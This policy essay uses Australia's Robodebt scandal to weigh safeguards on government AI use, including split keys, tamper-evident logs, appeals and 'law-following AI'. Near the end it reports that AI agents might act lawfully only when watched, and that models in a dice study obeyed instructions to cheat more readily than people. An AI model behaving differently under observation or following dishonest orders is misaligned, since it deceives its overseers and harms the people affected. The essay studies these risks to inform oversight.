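Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job that pays 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight and claims no benefits for the other 13. Her tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, so the software calculates:

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

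To keep the numbers simple, suppose that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above 100 dollars a fortnight. The software concludes that she received too much while she was unemployed:

0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

13 × $450 = $5,850

The department also charged a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which brings her bill to 6,435 dollars. She actually owes nothing.

Income averaging works reasonably well for someone with a steady job all year, but few people with steady jobs claim benefits. It worked especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide (Austaxpolicy). Peter Whiteford, a public policy professor who later analysed the scheme for the inquiry, warned about averaging in 2017 and remembered thinking "they can't possibly have done that" (ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

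The woman in the example could show that she did not owe the debt by finding her old payslips or bank statements. But the letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they did not include a telephone number, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. If she did not reply, the government could take the money from her tax refund or her future benefits.

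The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,070 dollars each, and collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach gave these totals when he approved a settlement for the victims (Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

Many of these people cost the government more than they paid in tax, as most citizens would if AI took their jobs. It therefore matters that the government looked for savings among people who were poorly placed to fight back.

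### How the warnings got lost

The Department of Social Services made welfare policy, and the Department of Human Services paid the benefits and built Robodebt. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging income might be inconsistent with the law. Some staff at Human Services also had doubts. Tenille Collins, an assistant director, worried that the proposal was going forward without testing (Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

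In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, signed a briefing that warned the plan would need new legislation. By early March the version for the cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal warning had disappeared. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him of corrupt conduct, but its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

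By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn a lot of public criticism, and in January 2017 the Ombudsman began to investigate. Social Services gave his office the 2014 legal advice along with a new opinion that was more favourable to averaging. The royal commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during this investigation. In April his office concluded that Robodebt complied with the law.

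Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded to the criticism by using welfare recipients' information in the media. The royal commission called this an abuse of his power because it discouraged other people from complaining.

The appeals tribunal did better than the Ombudsman. Between 2016 and 2022, it made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was not a lawful way to prove a debt. He had ordered the department to answer several legal questions, but it left two unanswered and did not attend the hearing. He ruled against Robodebt four more times that year (The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). In September he learned by email that the government would not renew his appointment, though nobody has shown that his rulings were the reason.

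The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge Carney's first decision. The department accepted the result in that case and kept using averaging in all the others. It could do this because the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions, so the next person with the same complaint could not find out about them. In May 2018 an official advised against appealing another ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Elizabeth Bundy, the official who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

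Even a perfect tribunal would have helped only the people who appealed. The 545 decisions on averaging amount to about one for every 800 people who received an unlawful debt.

Another body, the Administrative Review Council, could have noticed the pattern in the rulings and reported it to parliament. But the government stopped funding the council in its 2015–16 budget, which also launched Robodebt. Parliament never repealed the law that created the council.

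### The court case and the compensation

A Federal Court judgment would be public and much harder for the department to ignore. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, and the department cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, also sued. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the government agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid, and it stopped raising debts based only on averaging.

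In 2020 the government reduced all the averaged debts to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024)). The government agreed that year to pay victims a further 112 million dollars to settle a class action, and the Federal Court approved it in June 2021. Morrison's government did not set up an inquiry, but his party lost the 2022 election and the new government appointed the royal commission that August.

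The commission published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The victims went back to court, and in June 2026 Beach approved another 475 million dollars in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*).

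Under the settlement, many people will receive a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars. Others can ask for an individual assessment, which may take until July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their most important admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

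Australia eventually corrected much of this, but only after the government faced a court case it could not avoid and lost an election.

### Rules in law, several signatures and expiry dates

Ring-fenced funds and capped votes limit what a government can do with its shares in an AI company. If the government can also run the company's models, it needs limits on how it uses them. One proposal is for the legislature to set these limits in a published law. For example, a law creating a public AI laboratory could forbid the government from using the laboratory's models to rank citizens by their political opinions.

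Courts would enforce such a law when someone sued, but a government with a majority could amend it, or officials could break it in secret. In 1978 Congress required the American government to get a special court's approval before spying on people in the United States to gather intelligence. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency (NSA) listen to some international calls without this approval, and Justice Department lawyers told him it was legal. The press exposed the programme in 2005. In 2008 Congress loosened the law and gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

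A second safeguard is to require several office-holders to approve the most sensitive uses. Britain does this for its most intrusive surveillance warrants, which generally need approval from both a minister and a senior judge. Cryptography could help enforce such a rule for AI. Engineers can split the digital key to a model into five parts, with any three needed to unlock it. A president who held one part would then need two other holders to agree.

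Splitting the key works only if the president doesn't choose everyone else who holds a part. After *Trump v. Slaughter* he could probably dismiss any holder who worked in the executive branch, so some parts should go to people outside that branch. American courts might object, because they have limited Congress's power to take part in executive decisions. A president could also get around the key by ordering engineers to keep an unlocked copy of the model.

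Expiry dates are a simpler safeguard. The government's permission to use AI for some purpose would end after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. Supporters would then need a majority to keep the permission, instead of opponents needing one to end it.

The Patriot Act gave the American government a temporary power to obtain business records, and the NSA secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed this to the press. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the mass collection, and in 2020 it let the power lapse. But Congress had renewed the power several times before Snowden's leak, when the public and many members did not know how the NSA was using it. A government can also attach a renewal to an urgent spending bill that few legislators dare to oppose.

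### Equal access, logs and whistleblowers

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving more than one branch of government access to the most capable models. The legislature would have to enforce this through its control of the budget. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office, which confidentially calculates the cost of policies for any member of parliament, including the opposition, is a modest precedent. A similar office could run a copy of the state's best model for legislators, and the courts could have their own.

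A government could quietly undo this by giving the others an older model or too few computers to run it. It could also cut the office's funding, as Australia's government did with its review council. Even a good model is of limited use to an opposition that cannot see the government's documents.

Logs deal with part of that problem. The government's AI systems would record every order and what they did in response, and outside auditors could read the records. To make changes visible, the system would give each record a short code that depends on both the record and the previous code:

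codeₙ = H(recordₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function, a calculation that produces a completely different code if even one letter of a record changes. If officials alter record 50, every code from the 50th onward changes. An auditor who received the latest code each evening would notice the next day, even without having seen the records.

The auditor could not tell from the codes whether a record was true, or whether officials had run a second copy of the model without logging it. But the auditor could look for unlogged work by checking how much computing the government's machines had done. This works only if the auditor is independent of the people giving the orders. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who audit federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. The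 Government Accountability Office would be a safer choice, since it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head.

Whistleblowers can report what the logs leave out. A good law would let staff take evidence of illegal AI use to an auditor or a legislative committee, and let them sue if their employer punished them for it. Courts would enforce these protections, but a prosecution can frighten people even if it ends in a lenient sentence. Richard Boyle, an Australian tax official, revealed aggressive debt collection at the tax office in 2018. Courts later ruled that the whistleblower law protected his disclosure but not the way he had gathered his evidence. He pleaded guilty to some of the charges, and in 2025, after the case had dominated his life for years, a judge let him go without recording a conviction. A government could also classify so much about its AI that staff could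 hardly report anything without committing a crime.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

A person who loses a benefit because of an AI system should know that a machine was involved, get a reason she can understand and be able to appeal to a human. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation on departments' websites, and publication of the rules and algorithms so independent experts could check them. It also suggested a body that could audit automated decisions. The government promised to consider creating this body and a new legal framework (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*).

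Parliament also replaced the old appeals tribunal in 2024. The new one must publish its important decisions and tell ministers about recurring problems, and it can make a department attend a hearing. Its president can send an important case to a panel of senior members, whose decision other members must take into account in similar cases. The same law brought back the Administrative Review Council.

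Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017, the month of Carney's first decision. But he acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle the case, much as it cancelled Masterton's debt. The tribunal would then have had to find another case, and the department could have settled that one too. A government could also act more openly, by appointing friendly tribunal members, shortening the time for appeals or cutting legal aid.

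In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individuals' rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. The royal commissioner also worried that preventing another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

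Appeals also can't protect people from secret surveillance, however tribunals are reformed. People can appeal a welfare debt because they receive a bill, but they aren't told when the government reads their messages. For surveillance, auditors and the people who must approve it therefore matter more than appeals.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Robodebt's software applied the averaging rule as its designers intended, and it could not have detected that the rule was illegal. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called machines that work properly "embodiments of law", but parliament had never passed the rule that Robodebt embodied.

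A more capable system might have objected. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents (systems that can do computer work on their own) should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. If a minister told such an agent to break into an opponent's email, it would refuse, however the minister phrased the order. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and argues that a government with many of them would be much more prone to tyranny than one with human staff, some of whom would refuse illegal orders.

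The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents, whereas today the law places them only on people and on organisations that act through people. It would also require developers to build agents that comply with those duties, at least for high-stakes work such as government. Making developers or users pay for the harm an agent causes could also help, but it is a weak deterrent in government because legal immunities often protect officials and the state.

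Older plans for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, since current models can read and discuss ordinary legal texts fairly reliably. They expect future agents to find the relevant laws, keep up with changes to them and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

The outcome depends largely on which lawyer the agent consults. If a department's own lawyers made the final decision, they would have advised an agent working on Robodebt against averaging in 2014, but in 2017 they would have given it the opinion that the royal commission found to be wrong. American agencies have a similar problem. In February 2025 Trump ordered federal employees to follow his and the attorney general's interpretation of the law in their official work. An AI agent under the same order would accept whatever the president's lawyers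 told it, unless a court had ruled otherwise.

An agent that relied entirely on its own reading of the law could block a lawful policy that it had misunderstood. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to follow court rulings, refuse clearly illegal orders and report doubtful ones to someone outside the department. Without such reports, officials could ignore a refusal and give the job to another system.

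It is also unclear how much of the law these agents would have to follow. O'Keefe and his co-authors want a broad set of duties and give core parts of constitutional and criminal law as examples. Robodebt mainly broke the detailed rules for calculating benefits, so an agent that followed only those core laws might have helped to run it.

If parliament changes the law, a law-following agent obeys the new one. That is democratic, but it offers no protection against a bad law. The government could have asked parliament to legalise averaging in 2015, and if parliament had agreed, the agent would have sent out the debts, though the public would at least have had a debate first. A ruler who can change the law by decree, as Kuwait's emir did when he suspended parts of the constitution, could make the agent comply without parliament's agreement or a debate, unless its developers had trained it to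 question where a law came from.

Laws can also be hard to apply to AI systems because many depend on a person's intent, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes. The Robodebt victims' strongest later claim required evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. If an AI system had designed the averaging and no official had looked closely, the victims might have been unable to show that anybody knew.

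An agent might also only appear to follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that without a way to verify compliance, developers could end up rewarding systems that behave lawfully only when watched. Marks and colleagues' experiment with hidden objectives suggests that inspectors would need access to the model's weights and training data.

Few published tests have put a model in the position of an official who receives an unlawful order. The closest evidence comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people and AI models to report dice rolls on behalf of someone who earned more for higher numbers. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models obeyed far more often than the people did. Cheating at dice is much less serious than arresting a political opponent, and newer models may behave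 better. But the result gives no reason to assume that a model will refuse an order just because a person would.

More than 30 scholars, including O'Keefe, still described law-following AI as only "plausibly desirable" in May 2026 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). A determined government can also easily get around it by using software that cannot refuse, which was enough to run Robodebt.

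### What would have stopped Robodebt

The entries in this table are judgements about what each safeguard would probably have done from 2015 to 2019.

| Safeguard | Effect on Robodebt | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of use in published law | No difference | The law already required officials to use fortnightly income |
| Several signatures | Stopped it, if one signatory was an independent lawyer | Ministers approved a proposal that left out the legal warning |
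| Expiry after two years | Possibly shortened it | Parliament would have voted on it in 2017, after months of public criticism |
| Equal AI access for courts and opposition | Little or no difference | They lacked documents more than computing |
| Tamper-evident logs and outside auditors | Shortened it | An auditor could have compared the 2014 advice with what officials told the Ombudsman |
| Whistleblower protection | Possibly shortened it | Some staff knew about the problems but felt unable to speak |
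| Notice, reasons and appeal, with published rulings | Shortened it, perhaps by 32 months | Others could have relied on Carney's decision of March 2017 |
| Law-following AI | Stopped it or made no difference | The result depends on which laws it followed and whose reading it accepted |

The cabinet committee was already a group of office-holders who had to agree, but its members relied on the same misleading document. Requiring an extra signature therefore helps only if the signatory can get the facts independently. The royal commission recommended something close to this when it asked that any legal advice on whether a plan needs new legislation go to cabinet with the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the royal commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how departments deal with the Ombudsman.

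The estimate for appeals assumes that the department would have obeyed a published ruling. Robodebt ran for about 52 months, 32 of them after Carney's first decision, so obeying that decision would have shortened the scheme by more than half. Publication would have let journalists, legal aid lawyers and the opposition quote the ruling, making it much more embarrassing to ignore.

An expiry date might have worked because the government lacked a majority in Australia's upper house, the Senate, and would have needed votes from other parties to continue the scheme. In a parliament the government controlled, the vote might have been a formality. The expiry date would also have had to apply to the software itself, because parliament had never passed a law authorising income averaging, so there was no such law to expire.

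These safeguards seem more effective against a scheme like Robodebt than against a would-be dictator. The officials who misled the Ombudsman and avoided appeals were afraid of what would happen if the public found out. The government stopped averaging incomes in November 2019, when it could no longer defend the practice in court. A president ready to defy the courts would not stop because of a published ruling or an auditor's report, although both could still warn the soldiers and officials whose help he needed.
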